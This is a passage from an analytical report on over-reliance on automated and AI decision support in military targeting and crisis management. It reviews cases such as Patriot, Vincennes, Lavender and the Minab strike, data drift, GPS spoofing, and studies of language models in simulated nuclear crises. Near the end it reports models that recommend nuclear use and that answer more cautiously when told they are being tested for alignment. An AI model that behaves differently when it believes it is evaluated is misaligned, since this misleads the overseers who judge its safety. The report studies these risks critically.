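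The dispatchers followed the tool's low-confidence recommendations about as often as its high-confidence ones, even though the high-confidence ones were more accurate. The West Point cadets, by contrast, reacted to a claim about testing that had no bearing on accuracy. The setting may explain the difference, since a dispatcher with several patients waiting has less time to consider how confident the tool is than a student has in a survey.

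In Copenhagen, where most of the software's cardiac-arrest alerts were false, dispatchers missed some arrests that it had flagged. The Swedish dispatchers relied more on their tool, which was right much more often. Professionals may therefore learn how reliable a tool is overall without learning which individual recommendations to doubt, but two trials with different tools and tasks can't establish this.

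A good overall record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 200 correct recommendations, users have less reason to check the next one. The advice in the aircraft test was right half the time and could hardly build that confidence, so the test may underestimate over-reliance on good tools.

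### From ten rounds to a night shift

None of these military experiments tested a tired team over hundreds of decisions. The aircraft test had ten rounds, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. The Australian participants made 12 decisions each. In every experiment, a wrong decision had no effect on the next one.

Even a low rate of over-reliance matters over a long shift. If a team handles 300 recommendations in a night and the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, 15 recommendations will be wrong. The table shows how many of these people would miss, assuming they catch each one independently. The first two rates come from the West Point comparison. The third is invented, to represent a team too tired or busy to check properly.

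| Share of wrong advice that people follow | Expected errors that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 1.2 | 73% |
| 18.2% | 2.7 | 95% |
| 50% | 7.5 | More than 99.9% |

A team as careful as the cadets would therefore still act on at least one wrong recommendation on most nights. Whether that matters depends on the recommendation, since taking a slower road only delays a convoy but a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

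Counting errors is misleading when later decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose the software wrongly reports that a bridge is open, and an officer accepts this at the start of the shift. The next 40 route recommendations may then all be wrong, even if the software calculates each one correctly. Comparing the routes would not reveal the error, because they would agree with one another. An experiment with separate rounds would record this as one case of over-reliance, even though it could send drivers on 40 bad routes.

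Teams could catch more errors than individuals, or fewer. If two people each follow 18.2 per cent of wrong advice and check it independently, about 3.3 per cent gets past both. But if the second person assumes the first has already checked, the share stays at 18.2 per cent. The tests of individuals can't show which is closer to what happens in a real headquarters.

Time pressure probably increases reliance on the tool. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting this, and their own participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. The Israeli study suggests that high stakes can have the opposite effect, at least when people have time to consider civilian harm. A tired officer facing both pressures might follow routine recommendations too readily but still hesitate over a strike, which would fit both sets of results. Researchers would need to test both kinds of decision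 in the same shift to see whether this happens.

Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with the individual user's bias. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each recommendation may know that the tool is unreliable but have no time to act on it. Training might help the officer spot a bad recommendation sooner, but the officer still wouldn't have the minutes needed to phone a battery or look at a bridge. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the effect of such procedures through laboratory experiments with teams. These experiments could vary the orders while keeping the tool and the people the same.

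## What do accidents and recent wars show about reliance on automated advice?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The Army's procedures at the time encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system. In 1988 the crew of an American warship had made the opposite mistake by not believing correct information from their system. Both weapons sorted radar tracks by fixed rules rather than modern AI, but their crews had to decide, as users of newer tools do, whether to believe what the system showed them.

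### Patriot: following wrong advice

A Patriot battery's software can label each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile. It uses the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software fires unless a person stops it.

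*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises a 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board described a series of human and technical failures, and judged that the displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its guidance from 2002 made that mode the default. Automatic mode makes sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, but much less sense when many allied aircraft are in the air. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

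In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and operators approved the engagement of a wrongly labelled track. These operators had learned to react quickly and had little practice in questioning the label.

Identification between allies is difficult even without automation. An aircraft that does not answer an IFF query may be hostile, or its equipment may have failed. A 1991 US Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment could malfunction, but told crews who were short of time to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it did not give the correct reply. In a third incident in 2003, coalition forces instead mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

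Such mistakes still happen. On 1 March 2026, during the war against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. It was unclear whether the American aircraft had IFF switched on. Neither account mentions automated advice, so the incident is not evidence of automation bias. But any country that hosts allied aircraft could face the same confusion when enemy drones cross its territory.

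### USS Vincennes: disregarding right advice

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's naval system, AEGIS, had functions much like Patriot's. Later analysis found that AEGIS had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which seemed to justify firing.

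The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The Navy organised its crews to rely on people more than the Army did, with several qualified sailors helping to identify a track even when the system could do so automatically. This protects against misidentification by the system, but in this case the sailors introduced the error.

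It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected its output, and they present the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The 2024 review says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Someone who reads a correct label and overrules it needs a reason to trust the system more, whereas someone who never takes the label in needs a better display or a calmer room.

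The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how a trained crew can miss a correct warning. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots' reactions stalled the aircraft. The computer warned them of the stall, but it also gave so many other alerts that they found it very hard to understand what was happening.

### What is reported about Lavender and Gospel

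Israel's use of AI in Gaza is harder to reconstruct, because the public accounts come mainly from anonymous insiders and the Israeli military itself. Lavender produces lists of people and Gospel marks buildings, according to +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address and phone number. People who flee bombing also change address, so address changes are probably weaker evidence once a war has started.

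The best-known allegation is that officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported this in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The officers were well placed to know how their own units worked, but six people can't show how common the practice was.

The Israeli military denies that its use of AI endangers lives. In a statement quoted in a Washington Post article reprinted by the New Zealand Herald, it said the tools have "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. An officer could meet that requirement with a 20-second approval, so it doesn't contradict the allegation. The quoted statement contains no figures on accuracy or review times.

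Kahn and colleagues conclude, citing the Post's investigation, that the account of decisions in seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote without examining the evidence in detail, so it casts doubt on the original report but doesn't disprove it. The two accounts could each be true of different units. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to vary between sectors and commanders. Twenty seconds might also have been the time taken for a final approval after earlier checks.

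### Why a threshold can matter more than a hasty officer

An invented example shows how a commander's choice can outweigh an officer's care. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, and 90 per cent of them are fighters. Another 4,000 score between 70 and 90, and 60 per cent of them are fighters.

| | Threshold at 90 | Threshold at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| People wrongly on the list | 100 | 1,700 |
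| Wrong names left after a review that catches half | 50 | 850 |

The lower threshold leaves 850 wrong names after a careful review, while the higher threshold leaves 100 without any review. A diligent officer with the longer list may therefore still approve far more wrong targets than a careless colleague with the shorter one.

Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* relays +972's report that the army had "on several occasions" authorised killing more than 100 civilians to reach one Hamas commander. If that is correct, even perfect identification of the commander would not have saved those civilians. The same sources said the army bombed suspected militants in their family homes as a first option. Over-reliance on software would not explain these alleged policies. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972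 that the deaths in Gaza resulted from human decisions.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, gives the fullest account of how this worked. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, to several minutes.

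American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. The Pentagon put the total at 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news (2026), a Russian regional site relaying *The Atlantic*. These figures show the scale of the campaign, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because staff had chosen many targets before the war began. They also don't show how much slower the campaign would have been without Maven.

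### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some reports put the total above 170.

The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed and the school got three public entrances, according to Just Security. Satellite images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly set the coordinates without checking current images. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected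 to the main targeting database.

Accounts differ on the software's part in the mistake. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to KEYT. Two sources reportedly gave "expediency" as the reason. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the commanders rejected correct automated advice.

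Bloomberg's sources said some staff had trusted Maven's output too much because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. That would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts can be true, because they concern different people and possibly different software. A commander may have dismissed an alert in the target-development platform, while a planner later in the process saw the school in Maven without a warning. The reports also do not state how many other targets carried the same alert. If most did, the alert would have done little to help commanders find the ones that were dangerous to strike.

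| Claim | What it rests on | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The building had been visibly separate from the base for years | Commercial satellite images | Established |
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary military findings and a UN mission | Well supported, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target data were years out of date | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Well supported, but no official report confirms it |
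| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources speaking to CNN | Alleged |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials speaking to Bloomberg | Alleged |
| AI mistook the school for a military building | None of these accounts | Unsupported |

The articles about Minab draw on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) and Reuters (2026) both linked the strike to outdated data, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Most later articles on the role of AI repeat reporting by either CNN or Bloomberg, so they add no new evidence.

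UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That legal finding does not depend on which software was in use. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete by the autumn, but officials intended to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

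### Individual and organisational over-reliance

The table compares the causes in the four cases. For Gaza and Minab it includes allegations.

| Case | What operators did | Data and displays | Decisions from above | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Confirmed at least one wrong label | Software and displays unsuited to the mission | Automatic mode as the default, rote drills | Very little |
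| Vincennes, 1988 | Reported a climbing airliner as a descending military aircraft | Correct data | A preference for human judgement | A sea battle under way |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Allegedly approved targets in seconds | Scores based on indirect signs | Thresholds for confidence and civilian deaths | Allegedly rapid production of targets |
| Minab, 2026 | Allegedly expected Maven to flag old data | An old classification, and a correction in an unconnected system | A huge opening assault, few civilian-protection staff | Compressed planning |

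One way to separate individual from organisational over-reliance is to imagine replacing the operator with a colleague who has the same training, orders and time. If the colleague would probably make the same mistake, the organisation is the main cause. By this test, the Patriot case was largely an organisational failure. The Vincennes case is harder to classify, because another crew might have read the altitude correctly but would have been fighting the same battle.

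The Minab case points strongly to organisational failings. An analyst noticed the school, but the information never reached the people who chose targets. The Pentagon had also cut several of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, including the Central Command team, which went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether a review would have raised questions, but it would have given someone the explicit task of looking for civilians.

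Civil organisations can make the same mistake over a much longer period. At the UK Post Office, faulty accounting software that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system's users were not short of time or under attack. They still accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of branch managers were stealing.

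The number of wrong recommendations that people act on depends on three things:

errors that get through = *N* × (1 − *a*) × P(follow | advice wrong)

Here *N* is the number of recommendations and *a* is the share that is right. An operator can influence only the last term, and only partly, because superiors set the time for each check. Commanders largely determine *N* by deciding how many targets they want. They also affect *a* by choosing which thresholds to accept and which data to pay to keep current. If training halves the chance that an officer follows wrong advice, but the headquarters handles ten times as many targets of the same quality, five times as many errors get through.

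An organisation can also be right to rely on automation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer holds the correct angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy has repeated this brief manoeuvre many times, whereas an opening attack on another country offers no such record to learn from.

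### Why experiments and field reports disagree

In the Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system, military personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers, but reports from Gaza describe officers who approved almost anything. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the idea that people rubber-stamp AI advice so often that it risks becoming accepted wisdom without evidence. He is right that a few interviews can't establish a general human tendency, but the experiment left out much of what the officers described, so it can't show what happened in Gaza.

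In a war, an officer who rejects a recommended target may have to explain the decision to a superior who wants more targets, and then find a replacement. The officer could therefore approve the software's recommendations despite distrusting it. This would look like rubber-stamping to an observer, although the officer's attitude would be closer to algorithm aversion.

AI can also lead to more strikes even when officers approve a smaller share of the targets it proposes. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the human targets but only 45 per cent of the AI's, they would approve about 8,200 strikes a year instead of 90. Shereshevsky considers this increase a more serious risk than automation bias, because it could cause far more destruction even if every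 target were lawful. He presents this as theory, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would cause much less destruction without the software.

The accounts also depend on who gives them. Officers who approach journalists are more likely than others to be troubled by what they saw, while a military spokesperson has a strong incentive to describe careful procedures. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need a sample of wrong recommendations from real operations and a record of how many of those the officers approved, which neither the interviews nor the experiment provides.

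### Failures become public and near misses do not

The cases in this section are known because something went badly wrong. Patriot and AEGIS have also served successfully for decades, but inquiries rarely examine crews that correctly reject a wrong label. People outside the military cannot calculate Maven's error rate from one investigated strike on a school and 13,000 reported targets, because they do not know how many of the other strikes were mistakes.

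Counting the accidents that involve AI is a poor way to judge whether AI makes accidents more likely. If a headquarters puts nearly all of its targets through one system, that system will be involved in nearly every accident, even if it has no effect on the error rate. Suppose a force plans 950 strikes with software and 50 without it, and 2 per cent of each group hit the wrong target. Nineteen of the 20 mistakes then involve software, although the error rate is the same with or without it.

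The bias can also make the tools look safer than they are. The deaths of more than 100 children in Minab drew the attention of journalists, satellite analysts and the United Nations, whereas a wrong strike on a remote warehouse might go unnoticed. Near misses are even less visible. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Any of these might have led to another wrong strike, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many anomalies the function found and how many targets it checked.

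## Why do the tools fail when a crisis disrupts data, networks and time?

The Minab strike went wrong because of old data, and no network failure has been reported. In a crisis on a country's own territory, more can fail. Conditions may stop resembling the data a tool learned from, an enemy may feed it false information, power and networks may fail, and many organisations may lose the same service at once. Failures that leave the screen looking normal are harder to handle than a blank screen, because users may not realise they need to find another way.

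### Data unlike the training data

Tools that learn from data tend to be brittle, meaning they fail sharply when conditions differ from those in their training. An image detector, for example, learns which pixel patterns went with the label "tank" in its training pictures. If snow or the metal cages that crews weld on against drones cover the tank, some of those patterns disappear. The detector still returns an answer, and it may give a wrong one a high confidence score because it calculates the score from the same patterns.

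COVID-19 disrupted hospital software in this way, and a similar failure has appeared in wargames. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic games played by language models. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have reproduced the history in their training text instead of responding to the current position.

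If a model simply reproduced the textbook defence of a Baltic port, users would find that hard to detect, because the textbook answer usually looks sensible. CSET notes that data about combat are scarce, and that traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of the context, can be more valuable in such cases.

### The same screen with four times as many alerts

Even a modest loss of accuracy can overwhelm the people who check a tool's output. In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles pass through a region and 20 are hostile. A detector finds 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If smoke, snow and unfamiliar vehicles raise the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, the number of false alarms rises from about 100 to about 500.

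share of alerts that are real = (0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + false-alarm rate × 9,980)

| | Before the disruption | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | About 100 | About 499 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 3.5% |
| Time to check every alert, at two minutes each | About 4 hours | About 17 hours |

Each alert looks the same as before. The number of alerts has more than quadrupled, which ought to be a warning, but staff expect more alerts in a crisis. If they assume the detector still works as it used to, they will conclude from 517 alerts that there are about 470 hostile vehicles in the region, when there are 20.

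If the staff can spare only four hours, they can check fewer than a quarter of the alerts and should expect to find about four of the 18 hostile vehicles. They may also give up sooner. Before the disruption, 20 alerts in a row would all be false about 4 per cent of the time. Afterwards this happens about half the time, which gives an officer some reason to stop looking. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, but it would probably also miss some of the 18 hostile vehicles.

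This example understates how badly the tool can fail, since a disruption that raises false alarms can also hide real targets. If the detector finds only 60 per cent of the hostile vehicles, eight never appear on the screen.

### False positions over the Baltic

An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose. Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation in the Baltic are well documented in peacetime, although the reports concern ships and aircraft, not AI tools. Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites such as GPS, so a receiver can't calculate its position, while spoofing imitates the signals so that the receiver calculates a false position.

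Sweden recorded 55 incidents of interference with satellite navigation in its airspace in 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, about 20 times the monthly rate. They included jamming and spoofing, and the Swedish Transport Agency traced the interference to Russian territory, according to *Sweden Accuses Russia of Widespread GPS Jamming Over Baltic Sea* (2025), an AFP report in The Moscow Times. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but neighbouring countries describe the same trend. In Poland, cases involving aircraft rose from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025, Inside GNSS reported.

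Interference has also spread to the sea. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, had hardly any reports of it from Finnish waters before 2024. Since that summer, it has occurred almost weekly, mostly in the eastern Gulf of Finland. In January 2026, 13 European countries and Iceland jointly warned that interference was threatening safety at sea, according to GPS World's *Russian sabotage of Baltic Sea states is analyzed*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the incidents are becoming more severe and more sophisticated.

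A planning tool would treat a false position like any other data. Suppose spoofing places a fuel truck 30 kilometres north of its true position. The software looks for the truck nearest to a stranded column, calculates the route correctly and sends the wrong truck. If jamming had blocked the signal instead, the truck would have disappeared or stopped moving on the map, and someone might have phoned the driver. A simple check could catch a truck that jumps 30 kilometres in a minute, but it would miss a spoofer who shifts the position by a few metres at a time.

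Navigation satellites also supply accurate time. Traficom notes that many aircraft systems use it, so interference can affect more than navigation. Software that combines data from several sensors also uses it. If the clocks of two radars differ by four seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second appears in two places a kilometre apart. The software may then report two aircraft, even though both radars measured the position correctly.

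### When silence looks like calm

On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and full power did not return until the next morning. Mobile service also failed in many places. An outage like this can cut off a decision-support tool's data before it shuts down the tool. A headquarters usually has generators, but many of the people and sensors that report to it do not. The tool may therefore keep showing the last positions it received after half of the municipalities have stopped reporting.

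If a vehicle can travel at 60 kilometres an hour and its last reported position is 40 minutes old, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of that position, but the screen still shows it as a single point. A missing update causes even more trouble when users think it means nothing has happened, because a map that nobody has updated can look like a map of a quiet area.

How much an officer can learn from not receiving a report depends on whether the communications link works. In another invented example, the officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an enemy unit has crossed a river. No report arrives from an observation post that would detect and report a crossing 90 per cent of the time and never sends a false report.

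| State of the link | Chance of a crossing, given no report |
|---|---|
| Certainly working | 2.4% |
| As likely to be down as working | 12% |
| Certainly down | 20% |

Silence is good evidence that nobody has crossed the river only if the link is working. If the link is broken, the officer should not change their earlier estimate. A tool that turns the riverbank green after an hour without reports treats every silence as if the link were working. Ukraine faced the same ambiguity when American missile warnings failed to arrive in October 2026.

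The absence of an alert can mislead in peacetime too. When the Copenhagen software for recognising cardiac arrests was down, a dispatcher who saw no alert could not conclude that it had analysed the call and detected no arrest.

### One component, many users

Organisations can also fail at the same time because they depend on the same component. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres lost their computer systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

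Separate back-ups can give false comfort if they depend on the same service. Suppose a county administrative board, a healthcare region and a regional military staff each lose their planning tool one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three lose it on the same day about once in a million days. If all three tools run on one cloud service and fail only when it does, they fail together one day in 100. Each organisation's own records would look the same in both cases, so none could discover the shared weakness alone.

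Telecommunications, power companies and automated port equipment all use time signals from satellites, according to DailyMare's *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet*. The article relays a warning from researchers that interference could cause failures in several sectors at once, but it reports no such failure. It also notes that no monitoring network covers the whole Polish coast, so operators there might have trouble finding out why their equipment had stopped.

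A language model can also be a shared component, and its failure would not look like an outage. If three staffs ask the same model whether a bridge is a likely target, three matching answers are much weaker confirmation than matching answers from three analysts would be. League and Dawson make a similar point about wargames, where running one model a thousand times measures that model very precisely but can't reveal a bias present in every run.

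### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have looked for such biases by putting language models into simulated crises, mostly as national leaders. A much-cited 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues gave one model at a time control of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). All five models escalated suddenly and in no predictable pattern.

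Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, again with ten runs per setting. Asking it to write private notes on de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score to 3.33. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a few words can greatly change how much this model escalates. Other words could presumably reverse the effect, and the score did not measure whether the countries gained anything from restraint.

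*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

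GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with deadlines. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time frame may behave very differently under another. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario's story.

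The rules also favoured escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession would usually have cost territory. A large enough lead won the game. Random accidents also made some moves more forceful than the model intended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser action that an accident then escalated. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

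League and Dawson ran a less restricted game than Payne's and got a different result. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries found ways out of a border crisis, even after one received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each of the three versions only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They don't know which difference between the studies mattered.

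Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a limited defeat, so a model trained on it has more examples of escalation to follow. Both explanations could be right, since a model might need a goal before it draws on those examples. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, with and without a set goal and a menu of options. This would cost little and would at least test their explanation.

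### Models as advisers

Some studies ask models for a recommendation, which is closer to how staff would use them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models. They changed the country and added sentences about the threat to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers.

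The instability matters more for a headquarters. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with ten minutes will probably ask once and see one confident recommendation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

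The language used can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Four other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs under every condition. The high rates partly reflect the set-up, because a launch guaranteed victory and the models were told that their leaders expected to win.

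Touchent tested English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, but not Swedish, so a Swedish headquarters that has tested a model in English can't assume that it will give the same advice in Swedish. One of the four models that nearly always launched came from Mistral. NATO's version of Maven supports Mistral's models, though they may behave differently there, where the instructions and data differ.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had less effect on their answers, but the evidence that civilian deaths had more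 effect was weak. An agency that buys a model because it gave cautious answers in an obvious safety test may find it less cautious in daily use.

### From a simulated leader to a real staff

In Payne's game, the model's choices took effect automatically. In practice, a staff officer can reject a model's advice, ask again or phone a colleague, and the commander may never see the advice. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people decide. None of these experiments included a person who received the advice and then had to act, so they can't show how often a model would change a human decision.

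They do show what kind of advice might reach the staff. If a model offers a port blockade, an air strike and a show of force, the commander may choose the mildest of the three without noticing that the list leaves out negotiation. Officers who know the subject could add it, but they would be less likely to do so late at night with a deadline approaching, the condition that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most.

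The nuclear scenarios are also very different from most decisions in Nordic or Baltic total defence, so a model's threats of nuclear war are poor evidence of how it would advise on closing a harbour after suspected sabotage. A better test would give many staffs the same harbour crisis, provide half of them with a model's advice, and compare their decisions. Researchers could also give some staffs deliberately escalatory advice to see how many follow it.

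### Skills that fade with routine use

When a tool fails, somebody has to notice and then do the work without it. Both require practice, and people lose that practice when a tool works well every day. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

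Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Headquarters work is more like these mental tasks than like steering an aircraft, although the study did not test military planners or emergency managers.

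Loss of skill would make each kind of failure worse. An analyst who no longer looks at raw images is less likely to notice that snow is causing detector errors, and a navigator who no longer takes bearings may not notice a false position. During a network outage, a convoy order that used to take 120 minutes by hand might take 200, just as demand for such orders rises. When a shared component fails, every organisation needs its most experienced people on the same day, so none can lend them to another.

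Shipping has kept more of its older methods than many offices have. Daily Sabah reported that coast guard officials have advised mariners to carry paper charts and make sure they can navigate without satellites, and that shipping companies in the region are prepared to use radar and charts. Headquarters staff may have fewer manual methods to return to. An officer who learned planning with a language model would have to learn to do it manually for the first time during an outage.

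## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance, and have they been tested?

Practising the manual method maintains a skill, but it doesn't stop people from following bad advice while the tool is working. Researchers have tested several safeguards against that, mostly on students, online workers and doctors. A good safeguard helps people tell right advice from wrong, whereas one that only makes them more suspicious will lead them to reject more of both.

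*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how an AI tool presented its advice. The presentation changed how often participants followed the tool, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. They overrode the tool in 30.5 per cent of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they introduced an error about twice as often as they corrected one.

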